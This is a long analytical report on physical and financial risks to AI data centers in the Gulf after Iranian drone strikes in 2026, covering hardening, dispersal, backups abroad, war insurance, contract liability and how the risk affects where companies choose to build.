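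Hardening a data center seems affordable, although its cost is uncertain. The building, power and cooling account for roughly $6 billion to $9 billion of the $30 billion reported for Stargate UAE. If hardening made these 25 percent more expensive, it would add $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, or 5 to 8 percent of the total. Adding the same protection after a building is finished costs more. Hardening can also delay the opening, and the chips lose value during the delay.

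Brookings doubts that hardening, jamming and air defense would reliably protect a site against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. It also says that no deal with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. Owners therefore have good reason not to rely on hardening alone, but if they cannot stop every drone, it matters even more to limit the damage from those that get through.

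### Building underground

Rock gives much better protection than concrete. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs its Pionen data center in a former civil defense bunker in Stockholm, under about 30 meters of granite. In southwest China, Tencent has built tunnels into a hillside for about 300,000 servers.

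These sites show that the idea works, but not that it works at the scale of a gigawatt campus. Pionen is tiny by comparison. One of the largest, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, has a design capacity of about 200 megawatts. That would match the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, but it is a fifth of the full cluster and 4 percent of the 5-gigawatt plan.

Heat is probably a bigger obstacle than space to putting a large AI site inside a mountain. A gigawatt cluster fits into fewer than 7,000 of Nvidia's recent racks, which hold 72 chips each, but it would release close to a gigawatt of heat, all of which would have to be carried out of the mountain. The Lefdal data center uses cold water from the fjord beside it. In the UAE, the air is hot for much of the year and the sea is warm, so an underground site would need a large cooling plant on the surface. An attacker could shut down the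 site by hitting that plant, the power lines or the tunnel entrances.

Even so, the chips would probably survive. They make up most of the cost, so building underground would turn a possible loss of tens of billions of dollars into a long and expensive repair of the cooling equipment. Nobody has tunneled for a cluster this large, so the price is unknown. Tunneling would also take away much of the UAE's advantage in speed.

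### Spare power and cooling

Backup equipment protects against attacks on the grid and against hits that destroy only part of a site. If a hall needs four cooling units and has six, it can lose any two and keep running. The spares have to stand well apart, however, or one fire could destroy them all.

Full backup power for a 1-gigawatt site would take about 6 million liters of diesel a day, since generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Bringing in that much fuel during a war would be hard, and the storage tanks would be another target. A training cluster could save money by having only enough backup to save its work and cool down safely, then waiting for the grid, but an inference site that serves hospitals or banks could not shut down and wait.

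Spare transformers are probably the best value of these measures. A large one costs millions of dollars, while waiting two years for a replacement could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The owner should store the spare off site.

### What dispersal buys and what it costs

Dispersing computing across several sites reduces the damage from a successful attack but not the chance of one. Suppose again that 20 drones attack and defenders stop 95 percent, and that one drone getting through is enough to shut down a site. If all the computing is in one place, the owner has a 64 percent chance of losing everything. If the owner divides it equally among ten sites and the attacker sends two drones to each, the chance that at least one site goes down is still 64 percent. But each site has only about a 10 percent chance of being hit, so the expected loss falls from 64 percent of capacity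 to about 10 percent.

Ten sites are harder to defend than one because each needs its own radar coverage, interceptors and guards. The same air defenses spread over ten sites will stop fewer drones at each. In this example, dispersal reduces the expected loss as long as defenders still stop more than about 60 percent of the drones.

The example somewhat overstates the benefit of dispersal, because one drone would not shut down a 10-square-mile campus unless it hit something that all the buildings shared. A campus with separate substations and cooling for each building already has some of that benefit. Dispersed sites would also still be in the same small country, and Iran hit two of Amazon's zones even though they were miles apart.

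Dispersing inference across several sites has little effect on performance because each copy of a model works on its own. The main expense is extra land, grid connections, fiber and staff. Training is harder to disperse because the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and the sites exchange two bytes for each one after every step. That is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link carrying one terabit per second. If the computation in each step takes ten seconds, the chips will spend more time waiting than working, unless the system can compute and exchange data at the same time.

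Owners can buy more fiber or use a training method that exchanges less data. One such method, decoupled DiLoCo, cut the data exchanged a hundredfold in a test, and the same reduction would cut those 16 seconds to 0.16. But until someone shows that the method works for a frontier model, dispersal will suit inference better than training.

### Keeping copies abroad

Keeping copies in another country is the cheapest way to protect data and the only measure here that works even if the whole region becomes a battlefield. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack, and Estonia's "data embassy", a server room in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonian government records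 under Estonia's legal control.

A copy saves the data but not the computing power, so its owner still needs chips elsewhere. Each extra copy of a model's weights also gives spies another chance to steal them. RUSI asks whether national laws are flexible enough to let public services move abroad, and whether governments would accept other countries' dependence on data centers in their territory. To decide what to copy, a government also needs to know which of its critical services rely on which data centers, and RUSI warns that most states do not know this in enough detail.

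### The redesign of the UAE-US AI Campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. Six people familiar with the matter described the result to Reuters in September 2026, in a report carried by The Straits Times. Four of them said the UAE will probably replace the single campus with a network of data centers around the country. The redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. It probably also includes blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

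Officials are also considering building underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. Both are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so there would be less warning of an attack. Moving military data there would have a legal benefit, however, because it would separate that data from civilian systems.

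The first phase, Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead at its present site with some modifications to protect it from air attack. Its first two buildings were partly built three months before the war, so engineers can add protection around them but cannot easily put them underground. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base. Binnie notes that launchers for the UAE's Patriot and other air-defense systems were on show there in May 2025. Any that remain could help cover the cluster, but the base also attracts attacks, which may put the site at risk.

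G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. It told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" against standards for security and resilience. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule.

Building underground fits a wider change in Emirati planning. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai may also put parts of its new main airport below ground. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary" for Gulf states that had long promoted themselves as safe havens.

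In December, Khazna announced construction milestones for the first 200 megawatts of the campus and for a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to Aletihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026). Nagraj reports that the Ajman center is also due for delivery. It gives the UAE a second large AI site, but Khazna had planned it before the war, so it is not evidence that the redesign has begun. Neither G42 nor the government has published a new master plan.

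Of the reported changes, dispersal would do the most to limit what one attack could destroy, and it is easiest to apply to the 4 gigawatts still unbuilt. The first gigawatt will depend much more on air defense.

### Who should provide the defense

Companies can pour concrete, buy spare transformers and copy their data abroad without anyone's help, but only the state or an ally can run air defense. Governments sell Patriot systems to other governments, and an interceptor fired near Abu Dhabi has to avoid airliners and friendly aircraft. UNIDIR points out that companies designed their data centers as commercial sites, with plans for natural disasters but not for military attack.

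A government with few interceptors left has to choose between defending an AI cluster and defending a desalination plant, and it should protect the drinking water first. A company that relies on the state to defend its site may therefore be left without protection during an attack.

It is also unclear who should pay. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centers, and what the companies would owe in return. The argument for charging the companies is that they chose the location and will keep the profits, and that they have less reason to build somewhere safer if taxpayers cover the whole cost of defense. But the UAE invited these companies in and wants the influence that large-scale computing may bring, so it also has reasons to pay.

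Interceptor drones are cheap enough that companies could pay for defenses around their own sites and have the armed forces operate them. Having company staff operate them would be riskier, because if the site is a lawful target, employees who shoot down an enemy's drones could lose their protection as civilians. Launchers are military objectives wherever they are, so putting them beside the server halls gives the enemy a lawful target there. Placing them some distance away would reduce that danger, provided they could still cover the site.

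## Who pays when war damages a data center?

When a drone damages a data center, the companies that own the building and chips usually bear most of the loss. Ordinary property insurance excludes war, and the separate war cover that owners can buy is far too small for a large AI site. How much of the remaining loss they can pass on to customers, lenders or the host government depends on their contracts.

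### How one loss spreads

Suppose a drone starts a fire that does $1 billion of damage to an AI data center in the Gulf. One company owns the building and its power and cooling systems, and loses $300 million. A cloud operator leases the building and owns the chips, and loses $700 million. An AI company rents computing time from the cloud operator. The site has $100 million of war-risk insurance, about the most a leading broker thought it could arrange for one Gulf property in April 2026.

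The insurer pays at most $100 million. If the two owners split it in proportion to their losses, the building's owner still has $270 million in uncovered losses and the cloud operator has $630 million.

The cloud operator may also have borrowed against the chips. If it owes $500 million, it still owes that money after the chips burn. Loan contracts usually give the lender first claim on the insurance money, so the operator's $70 million would go towards the debt. If the borrower is a separate company with no other assets, and its parent gave no guarantee, the lender could lose the remaining $430 million.

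The AI company probably stops paying for computing it no longer receives, but it has to find chips elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. The lease determines whether the cloud operator can stop paying rent on the burned building. The host government owes nothing unless it promised to pay or broke a legal duty to the companies, but it loses money as an investor if it owns shares in one of them.

### What insurance covers

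Standard industrial property policies and the business interruption cover that replaces lost income typically exclude acts of war, according to MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage*. Insurers can pay for ordinary fires because few customers have one in the same year, but a war can damage thousands of insured buildings at once. British insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage on land, after the bombing of Spanish cities showed how large the claims could be.

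It can be unclear whether a war exclusion applies. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that one did not apply to the drug company Merck's losses from NotPetya, a cyberattack that the American government blamed on Russia's military. It is much harder to dispute that an exclusion applies to wartime drone strikes for which Iran claimed responsibility.

An owner who wants cover for war damage has to buy a separate war-risk or political violence policy. Before 2026 many Gulf companies did not, because they could not justify the expense of insuring against something they never expected to happen. MEED's sources put the usual coverage limit for a refinery or gas terminal at $200 million to $500 million. One of them said the owner of an $8 billion refinery could not have bought enough cover to rebuild it.

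Insurers also pay slowly. An owner typically gets 20 to 30 percent of the claim at first, more once the engineering work is complete, and the rest at the end. The process can take 18 months to two years. A rich owner can start rebuilding before the money comes, but MEED's sources said many were waiting for the danger of another attack to pass.

Some losses occur without damage to the insured site, such as when an attack on the grid cuts power to a data center. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) reports that three financial regulators have taken different approaches to outages and that none has settled who pays. Customers can buy cover for the failure of a supplier they depend on, but it may also have a war exclusion. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, advises customers to test those exclusions before they need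 to claim.

### When a contract excuses failure

Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot meet its obligations because of an extraordinary event beyond its control. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has one that lists war as such an event. The agreement also generally limits Amazon's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so a bank that lost valuable records could recover only a small part of their worth. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

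Hickey and colleagues explain that if a clause does not mention war and covers only unforeseeable events, the other side can argue that everyone knew about the danger when they signed. That argument was already plausible in the Gulf before 2026, and it would be very strong against a company that signed after the March strikes. Courts also ask whether the company took reasonable steps to limit the harm. A cloud operator might get little help from the clause if it promised to keep a backup elsewhere but kept every copy of its customers' data in one threatened building. Some American government contracts require essential services to continue even in a crisis.

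A company may have a claim against the host state if the state suspended payments, took over the site or failed to protect it. If the company's contract with the state provides for arbitration, it can enforce an award against the state's commercial property in more than 170 countries, though sovereign immunity may protect some of that property. Investment treaties can also let a foreign company sue the state directly. These treaties usually guarantee "full protection and security", but this requires only reasonable care, and a state that intercepted more than 90 percent of incoming drones could argue that it had taken such care. Many treaties also make exceptions for national security. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but had none with the UAE when the US and the UAE announced the campus, so an American company there would need to have invested through a subsidiary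 in a country that had a treaty with the UAE.

The attacker could in principle be made to pay. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a United Nations commission awarded victims about $52 billion and took the money from Iraq's oil income. It finished paying in 2022, more than 30 years after the invasion. The UN Security Council could impose this on Iraq because Iraq had lost the war and the council's permanent members agreed. Neither condition holds for Iran, so companies cannot rely on Iranian compensation to rebuild.

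### What Amazon paid

Amazon waived all usage charges for March 2026 in its UAE and Bahrain regions, a move that Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) called highly unusual. The waiver cost an estimated $150 million, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026). AWS's worldwide sales averaged about $12.5 billion a month that quarter, so the two regions would have brought in a little over 1 percent of that.

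At the end of April, Amazon said it had suspended billing while it restored normal operations, according to *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* in Tom's Hardware. This spared customers from paying for a broken service but did not compensate them for lost data, lost business or the work of moving.

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed with American regulators, lists $447 million in "other operating expense" for the first quarter, up from $308 million a year earlier. Amazon attributed the expense mainly to the damaged data centers, write-downs of other assets and the gradual write-off of intangible assets, such as acquired brands. It gave no separate figure for the war damage.

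The $139 million increase is only a rough measure of that damage, because the other parts of the item may have changed too. Even the whole $447 million equals only about 3 percent of AWS's operating profit that quarter. But the full cost must be higher, because the quarter ended on March 31, the day before the second confirmed attack in Bahrain and months before Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data there.

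Amazon could easily absorb the loss from a war-damaged data center, since it held more than $100 billion in cash. A smaller company that had borrowed to build one large cluster could go bankrupt.

### What war cover costs

The best-known price comes from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, quoted him on April 2, five weeks into the war. He said the annual price of a policy paying up to $100 million for damage from war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 before the war to $5 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite this 1,900 percent increase as a nineteen-fold surge, which made the new price 20 times the old one.

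A second, higher estimate came from the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings, which put war cover for Gulf real estate at about 6 to 8 percent of the property's value, up from well below 1 percent in peacetime, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed much lower rates in their financial model, with insurers charging 0.5 percent of a project's capital cost per year after a short war and 1 percent in a long one.

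For a $30 billion project like Stargate UAE, the differences are enormous:

| Rate | Where it comes from | Yearly cost if applied to $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Aon, before the war | $75 million |
| 0.5% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, short war | $150 million |
| 1% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, long war | $300 million |
| 5% | Aon, April 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| 6–8% | S&P, reported in April 2026 | $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion |

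The last two rows are hypothetical, because nobody could have bought that much cover. Peiser said a developer could insure a single property for up to $3 billion before the war, a tenth of the project's cost. By April the maximum had fallen to about $100 million, or a third of 1 percent of the cost. An owner who paid $5 million for that policy would still have borne almost all the risk.

Even if insurers had offered more coverage, they would probably have charged a lower rate for the whole project. A $100 million policy on a huge site pays for the first $100 million of damage, which a single fire could cause. The last $100 million of a $30 billion policy would pay out only if an attacker destroyed nearly everything, which is much less likely and so should cost less to insure. The site also takes years to reach its full value, since the chips arrive near the end of construction.

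A price quoted during a war may not last a year. Peiser spoke six days before the April ceasefire. Quotes could have fallen after the ceasefire and risen again when the strikes resumed in June, but brokers do not appear to have published a comparable price for a Gulf data center since Peiser spoke. MEED's sources expected premiums for oil and gas sites to stay high for some time.

Some owners still pay the lower prewar rates. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force at those rates in the Middle East. Other owners may not be covered for a full year, even with a signed policy. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) warns of cancellations at short notice and of policies that exclude more of the region. An owner who loses cover this way may also breach a loan that requires it.

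The 0.5 and 1 percent rates are therefore reasonable assumptions for a long-term plan, but cover may not be available at those prices. At the rents assumed in the same model, even $1.5 billion would be less than one month's revenue from a gigawatt of new chips, so the shortage of cover is a bigger problem for Stargate UAE than the price.

### Why a huge campus is hard to insure even in peace

An insurer would rather cover 1,000 buildings worth $30 million each, in different cities, than one campus worth $30 billion. In the first case, it can expect a few fires a year and set its premiums to cover them. In the second, it will probably pay little for many years, but one disaster could ruin it.

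S&P expected insurers to collect up to $10 billion in data center premiums in 2026, twice what they earn from the world's airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026). The total loss of one $30 billion campus would use up three years of those premiums.

Insurers share large risks. Dozens of companies may each take a small part of one policy, then pass some of it on to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Snape (2026), in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, describes projects of more than $20 billion as too large for this traditional system. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, reports that up to half the value of the biggest campuses may be uninsured.

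*Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (Illien, Doenecke and Naik, 2026) reports that the Swiss insurer Zurich thinks the insurance industry may soon have to bring in other investors through securitization. In a typical arrangement, investors put up money and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Pension funds already take on hurricane risk this way. War risk is harder to sell to them because there is no long record for estimating the odds and an enemy can change its plans.

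In peacetime, an insurer can assume that a fire will destroy one building and not spread to the next. For a campus of ten separate buildings worth $3 billion each, the insurer may need to plan for a loss of only $3 billion. In a war, an attacker can hit several buildings on the same night, along with hotels and refineries that the same insurers cover. This is why the available cover shrank so much in March, although most Gulf data centers were undamaged.

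### Could governments act as insurers?

Governments have often helped cover war losses that private insurers would not. During the Second World War, Britain made property owners pay into a state scheme that compensated them for bomb damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped offering terrorism cover on many American buildings, and Congress created a federal program to share the losses. Under the current rules, each insurer pays its own losses up to a set amount, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a national limit. The government can recover some of the money through a charge on policyholders. The program is meant for attacks in the United States, so it would not help a data center campus in Abu Dhabi.

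Shipping offers a precedent from the same war. Mutual insurers that cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going ships gave 72 hours' notice that they would cancel war cover in the Gulf from March 5. Bolivar (2026) reports in *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market* that a $20 billion facility backed by the United States then entered the market.

Government backing did not make insurance cheap or the Strait of Hormuz safe. The price of insuring a trip through the strait still rose from 0.08 percent of the ship's value to 1 percent, according to The News' *Gulf insurance costs soar 12-fold despite Trump guarantee*. For a $120 million ship, that meant $1.2 million a voyage instead of $96,000.

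A government would find a data center harder to insure than a ship. A shipowner can buy cover for one voyage and then leave the area, but a data center is exposed every day for years. The $20 billion insurance facility could have covered more than 160 ships worth $120 million each, but Stargate UAE alone would have exceeded its limit.

The UAE is the most natural government to provide such cover because it already runs the air defenses and has the money. A $30 billion loss would be about 0.6 percent of what the Gulf's sovereign funds manage. However, the claim would come during a war, when the UAE might also be losing oil revenue and repairing its own infrastructure. The United States could insure the American-owned chips instead, but its taxpayers would then bear a risk that private companies chose to take in another country.

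The fee would show how large a subsidy the companies were getting. At 0.5 percent a year, a government would break even only if its losses averaged no more than one complete campus every 200 years. Nobody can calculate the odds, but after the strikes of 2026 that rate looks optimistic for the Gulf. To limit the subsidy, a government could make the owners bear the first few billion dollars of any loss. It could also refuse to cover sites without spare transformers or protective walls.

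## How much does the risk of attack change where companies build?

Even a small yearly chance of losing a site would cancel the financial advantage of building in the UAE, because that advantage was only a few percent. In practice, the strikes seem to have delayed commitments more than construction. None of the companies behind Stargate UAE has publicly withdrawn, and its first two buildings are finished, but in September OpenAI had reportedly still not signed a lease there.

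### What makes one location worth more than another

The most detailed public comparison is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They use it to value the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they add up twelve years of revenue, subtract costs and taxes, and add an estimate of what the business will be worth after that. They discount future income by about 6 percent a year because money received later is worth less. In the model, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

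They then changed one condition at a time to see how much value the American site would lose:

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

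A rough check gives nearly the same cost for a year's delay. At a 6 percent discount rate, $10 billion received a year late is worth about $9.4 billion today, a loss of nearly $570 million. A delay is expensive because it postpones all of the site's income, while electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's main assumptions. Cheap land or labor makes little difference because chips and servers, which make up most of the cost of building, sell for similar prices everywhere.

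If we ignore the war, the UAE ranks first, about 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, largely because projects there start running about two months sooner. Germany, where projects take 42 months, ranks last. Small changes in timing can change the ranking. If American projects opened nine months sooner, the United States would rank first, and if they opened a year later, it would rank fifth.

A lead of 3.5 percent is also small compared with the model's uncertainty. The estimate of how fast the UAE builds relies heavily on projections for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also cite a finding by the research group GovAI that the UAE has no substantial cost advantage in building data centers.

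The model assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every location, but revenue affects a site's value more than location does. Five percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. At that ratio, the UAE's lead would disappear if customers paid 2 percent less for computing there than in Texas. Customers might well demand a discount that large if they feared losing service.

### How the war changes the comparison

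Phillips-Robins and colleagues also ran two war scenarios for the UAE, which they call highly uncertain:

| | Without the war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs other than chips and servers, from disrupted shipping | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
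| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In a prolonged war, the UAE drops to sixth place. Delay accounts for much of the loss in both scenarios. A six-month delay reduces the value of an American site by about 3.5 percent, so a similar loss in the UAE would explain about two-thirds of the 5.2-point fall after a short war. A year's delay would explain about half of the fall in a prolonged war.

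By December 2026 the war had lasted nine months and strikes were continuing, which is closer to the prolonged scenario. But the first phase of Stargate UAE does not seem to have had the delay that both scenarios assume. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that this phase should be operating before the end of the year. The completed buildings may not yet hold a running cluster, and later phases could still be late, especially if the UAE moves them to new sites.

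Neither scenario includes a strike on the data center. The insurance premium is the only cost that reflects the risk of one, and no insurer was offering enough cover to replace a site of this size. An owner would have to bear most of the loss, so the risk needs a separate calculation.

### How much risk would cancel the UAE's lead?

Suppose a strike destroys the site with probability *p* in any given year, and the site's value falls evenly to zero over twelve years. On average the site has half its value left, so the expected loss is about *p*/2 of the original value each year, or about 6*p* over the twelve years. This loss cancels the UAE's 3.5 percent lead when *p* is about 0.6 percent a year.

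| Yearly chance of destruction | Expected loss of value | What is left of a 3.5 percent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% ahead |
| 0.6% | 3.6% | About level |
| 1% | 6% | 2.5% behind |
| 2% | 12% | 8.5% behind |

An owner would face a yearly risk of 0.6 percent if a war reached the UAE about every 17 years and each war had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the site. Nobody knows the real figures. The present risk is probably at least that high, because strikes are continuing and Iran has named Stargate UAE as a target. The average over twelve years could still be lower if the two sides reach a lasting settlement.

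Adding the insurance premium to this expected loss would count the same risk twice, because the premium is the price of having an insurer bear the loss. Only a partly insured owner has both costs, paying a premium and bearing the expected loss on whatever the policy leaves out. The war scenarios already include a premium, so subtracting 6*p* from their results would also double-count the risk.

The calculation leaves out losses that would lower the acceptable risk. Part of the value in the Carnegie model comes after the twelfth year, and a strike would destroy that too. In the extreme case where all of the value came at the end, a strike in any year would cost the owner everything, and the lead would disappear at a risk of about 0.3 percent. An owner who has just paid for the building and chips would also lose that money, which the model has already subtracted from the site's value.

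Other omissions have the opposite effect. The owner may be able to rebuild, and most strikes would probably damage a site without destroying it. Strikes that each cost a tenth of the site's value would have to happen ten times as often as strikes that destroyed it to produce the same expected loss. The UAE might also compensate the owner or guarantee a minimum income.

The same expected loss is also more serious for a company with most of its computing in a single Gulf cluster than for a company like Amazon, which could easily absorb the loss of a cluster. The more concentrated company should therefore insist on a much lower risk or a much larger financial advantage.

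### What companies have done since the strikes

OpenAI has shown the strongest sign of hesitation. American and Emirati officials had presented it as the first tenant of the UAE-US AI Campus, with plans to eventually take 20 percent of the capacity, or one gigawatt, the size of Stargate UAE. In September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had not signed a lease, and wrote that the deal appeared to be stalled (*The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper. A summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), made a stronger claim in its headline, that OpenAI had decided to pause its plans.

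The war may not be the reason the lease is unsigned. OpenAI may be negotiating over price, waiting for the UAE's redesign or short of money. Leases also fall through in peaceful places. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Microsoft abandoned a plan to rent capacity from the company Nscale northeast of London.

OpenAI says publicly that the project is on course. It told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure" and on the adoption of AI in the UAE, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi that include plans to use AI in handling government permits and in investment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Since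 OpenAI also wants Gulf money, it has good reason not to offend Abu Dhabi by publicly doubting the project. It could sell AI services to the Emirati government without putting chips within range of Iran.

Amazon has urged customers to move their data out but is also replacing damaged equipment in the UAE, so its behavior is mixed evidence of how much the risk of attack affects where companies build. Returning to a market where it already has customers is a smaller commitment than putting a new training cluster there.

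Gulf companies have mostly continued building. Emirati state-backed firms kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps at the height of the war to protect their workers, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The article also reports that Humain, the Saudi state company, wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, and that Humain says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule. In December another Emirati company, Centix Global AI, signed a framework agreement for the first part of a planned 200-megawatt campus in Al-Ain, an inland city, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

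Continued construction is weaker evidence of confidence than it seems. Chips account for most of the cost and usually arrive last, so a state-backed developer can finish a building and wait to see whether the war ends before anyone commits most of the money. Foreign companies signing long leases or installing their own chips would be better evidence of confidence. There is little evidence of either, although an unnamed American customer agreed in October to take 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia.

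Public statements that the plans stand are even weaker evidence, because the people making them often have an interest in the region's success. In June, speakers told a forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). People who doubt the plans can also have an interest in the outcome. Constellation Energy sells power to American data centers and would gain if companies built in the United States instead of the Middle East. Its head asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

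### Why companies still look abroad

American companies might have less interest in the Gulf if they could build freely at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In a separate survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed, so a change of government would not necessarily remove the opposition.

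Politicians have begun to respond with bans, and Brookings says some governors are turning to new taxes on the energy that data centers use. A few days after the midterm elections in November, OpenAI announced a "community compact" and promised to change how it builds (Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

Connecting to the grid is also slow. The wait can reach seven years in Northern Virginia, which already has many data centers. Companies can avoid it by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site powered this way takes 18 months to start running, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid. But turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. The United States also imports most of its large transformers,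 and AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the delays.

These delays raise the risk a company might accept in the Gulf. If an American site would open a year late, it loses about 5.4 percent of its value, and the UAE's lead grows to almost 9 percent. The yearly risk would then have to be about 1.5 percent to cancel the lead, more than twice as much as before. *UAE could move ahead in AI race* (Abigael, 2026) reports that speakers at a Dubai conference in December similarly suggested that power shortages elsewhere could help the UAE move ahead.

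But an American company that cannot build at home does not have to go to the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay puts the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, so a site in any of those three is worth at most about 5.4 percent less than an American site that opens on time. The UAE's lead over them is therefore less than 9 percent, and a yearly risk of about 1.5 percent would cancel it no matter how long the American delays lasted. Finland is within range of Russian missiles and India of Pakistani ones, but Canada is very hard to attack. The model does not show whether Canada could connect enough large sites quickly, because it values only a single 100-megawatt site.

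Even without the risk of attack, the Gulf could not host most of the expansion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI data centers worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Drawing 100 gigawatts all year would use about 880 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all the electricity the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023.

Concentrating data centers in the United States has its own dangers. The country already has most of the world's AI compute, and the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. A national moratorium, a regional blackout or sabotage at a few huge sites could therefore affect users worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend spreading capacity among allied countries, partly for this reason. A Gulf site would help in a crisis confined to the United States,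 but it would help little in a war between the United States and Iran, when it could be one of the first sites to fail.

### Which work can an exposed site do?

An August 2026 Brookings paper argues that the United States should ask which frontier AI assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether such infrastructure may be abroad at all. The paper sets out a research plan and does not yet rank any workloads or countries. Google's charitable arm funded the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer because it builds data centers around the world.

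The approach makes sense because losing a site can be a nuisance for one kind of work and a disaster for another. The important considerations are whether the work can move, whether anything would be lost for good, and whether the owner has enough chips elsewhere. Applied to the main uses of an AI site, they give roughly this result:

| Workload | If the site is lost | Suitable for an exposed site? |
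|---|---|---|
| Answering ordinary users' requests | Other sites take over, with some delay | Yes, if they have spare chips |
| Large jobs with no deadline, such as testing a model | The owner runs them again elsewhere | Yes |
| Services that need an almost instant response, such as control of industrial robots | A distant site may be too slow | Only if the equipment can operate safely without them |
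| Training a frontier model | The run resumes from a saved copy once another large cluster is free | Usually not |
| Research on unreleased models | The research stops, and rivals catch up | Usually not |
| Hospital, bank and government records | The records are gone if every copy was in the region | Only with a copy abroad |

Ordinary inference is the best fit for an exposed site, but the size of the site matters as much as the type of work. An owner that wants to be able to withstand an attack should put no more inference there than its other sites could take over. For OpenAI, that limit is probably closer to 200 megawatts than to a gigawatt.

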